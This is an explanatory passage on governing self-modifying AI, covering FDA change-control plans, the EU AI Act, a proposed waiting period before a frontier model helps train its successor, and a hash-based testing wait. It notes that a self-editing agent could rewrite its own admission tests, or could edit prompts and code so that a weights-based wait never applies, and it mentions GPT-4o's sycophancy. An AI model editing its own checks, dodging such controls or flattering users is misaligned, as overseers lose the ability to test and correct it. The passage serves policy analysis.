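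A made-up protocol shows why changes to such a device can be approved in advance. Suppose a retrained version must produce usable images in at least 216 of 240 new scans, or 90 per cent. If its true rate is 92.5 per cent, it has about a 94 per cent chance of passing. If the rate has dropped to 85 per cent, the chance is about 2 per cent. One modest study is enough to tell the good update from the bad one because the device has one job and experts agree fairly well on what a usable image looks like.

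The manufacturer's staff also collect the data, start the retraining and run the study, so the software does not make the change by itself. The guidance allows for automatic updates, but the device never revises the protocol used to evaluate it.

### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act applies the same idea to any "high-risk" system, a category that includes AI used in hiring, education and some products. Before selling such a system, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat this assessment after any substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn after its release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay within the law as it changes.

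The rule is shorter than the FDA's guidance and leaves more to the provider. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A company could therefore write the list of permitted changes and judge whether the list was good enough, although the authorities can demand the documentation later.

The rule is untested because the duties it belongs to haven't started. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Even then, the rule won't cover many self-modifying agents. A coding assistant isn't high-risk merely because it rewrites its own tools, since the high-risk category depends mainly on what people use a system for.

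### Which self-edits could anyone describe beforehand?

An agent that looks after a server could make changes of very different kinds, and a plan could describe some of them much better than others:

| Self-edit | What people could write in advance | What they would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Change a timeout | Any whole number from 30 to 60 seconds | Which number it will choose |
| Retrain the model on incident logs | The logs, the training method and the required scores | What else the model will learn |
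| Store a new procedure | Its subject, its length and the tools it may call | What the procedure will tell the agent to do |
| Rewrite the function that sets timeouts | The file, and a proof that every wait stays between 30 and 60 seconds | How the function will choose, and its effects beyond the proof |
| Rewrite the method of making edits | The files it may touch | The edits that the new method will produce |

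Retraining is easier to describe in advance than new code, but its results are much harder to read afterwards. A manufacturer can specify the data, the method and the pass mark before retraining, and the FDA accepts a description of that kind. An engineer can read an agent's finished code line by line but could not have said beforehand what it would contain, because the agent was used for its ability to think of something new.

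The plan can then describe a property of the code, such as a maximum wait time, instead of the code itself. Like a machine-checked proof, such a plan covers only the harms people have thought of.

In the last row, there is almost nothing left to approve. The meta agent's first instruction in Hyperagents was to modify any part of the code. That description of intended changes rules nothing out, so an impact assessment would have nothing to assess. Approval would depend entirely on the protocol, which for a self-editing agent means its admission tests. If the agent could edit the protocol too, the plan would no longer describe the system after the first such edit. The FDA sensibly requires a new application whenever the plan itself changes, which excludes open-ended self-modification almost by definition.

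A developer could still let the agent make the edits in the plan on its own and require a person to approve the rest. Something must then decide which edits are in the plan, and this is reliable only when a simple comparison is enough. A program can check that a timeout is between 30 and 60, or that only one file has changed, but it can't easily check whether a new procedure is "about backups" when one of its steps also deletes old customer records.

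### A wait between models

Another way to keep people involved is to limit how soon one change can lead to the next, without restricting what the changes can be. Erlang's restart limits capped how many repairs a supervisor could make within a set number of seconds. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a limit measured in months.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for American legislation on the most advanced AI, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A model significantly more capable than earlier ones would not be allowed to help improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggested an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

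The proposal is partly an attempt to separate harmless uses of AI in building AI from dangerous ones. Amodei describes these uses as a spectrum, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). At one end, companies have for years let models speed up calculations and write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, "without any human intervention and understanding". Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously. A required wait would keep a new model from starting on its successor the day it is finished, without stopping the harmless work as a ban on all AI assistance would.

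The wait is also part of a broader argument. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in the November essay, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait, 14 days rather than 60, because of commercial pressure. Amodei said that the period might grow and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately improving the next. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal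 systems. Those issues had presumably existed while development ran at full speed, which is some evidence that the extra time was useful.

### How much time would it buy?

A 60-day wait before researchers can use a new model delays the next one by less than 60 days, because they keep working with the old model in the meantime. Suppose the next model would take 120 days to build with the old model's help and 90 days with the new one's. During the wait, the researchers do half of the work with the old model. The new model then helps them finish the other half in 45 days. The total is 105 days instead of 90, a delay of 15 days.

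A 60-day wait would restrain a faster cycle more. If a new model appeared every 30 days, the wait would keep researchers working with a model two generations old. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's comparison with a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

Forecasters have tried to estimate the total effect with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a research group:

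| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

The first two columns of delays come from Lifland and the last from Gould and Bostock. Their agreement adds little confidence because they used the same group's model. Lifland's figures are medians from very wide ranges, and the longer wait assumes a start in January 2027 and a wait after every small improvement. In the same model, postponing one training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

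Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, but the proposed wait would provide only about four months. Lifland supports the wait but wants it to be longer, and would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown.

Besides the total delay, it would help human approval by giving testers at least 60 days with each new model before that model could influence its successor. They may now have none. Whether 60 days is enough depends on what testers look for. Sixty more days of the same tests would not have exposed the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

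### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large company with a single family of models can absorb but businesses now building many small custom models could not.

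This is a serious objection to part of the plan. If assessing each model cost $1 million, for example, a company with one model and $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice, while a firm with 50 custom models and $20 million in revenue would have to close. VandeHei and Allen also include the reply from safety advocates, who have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and customise them in ways that leave few safeguards.

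The objection is weaker against the wait. Amodei would require a wait only for frontier models that are significantly more capable than before, so a business that adapts a small model to its invoices would be exempt. The leading companies would have to wait most often, because they produce such models. But someone must decide what "significantly" means, and a large company has more money to spend arguing about it.

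### What would start the clock?

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a concrete form of the wait a few weeks before Amodei's essay. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, it may use that checkpoint only for safety tests. The period could start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems, such as those that appear only in long tasks or among many cooperating agents, take longer to surface.

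The rule would apply to a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Less capable models would be exempt, which partly answers Sacks. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too but decided against it, because developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. With training still running, a stronger model may be almost ready by the time people finish examining the current one.

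This form of the wait is strict for a system that retrains itself. Every update changes the fingerprint, so if the rule covered an assistant that retrained each night, the company's staff would always be using a version at least 10 days old. But an agent could rewrite its prompts, tools and control code without waiting, because none of these are weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved this way, and its model's fingerprint would not have changed.
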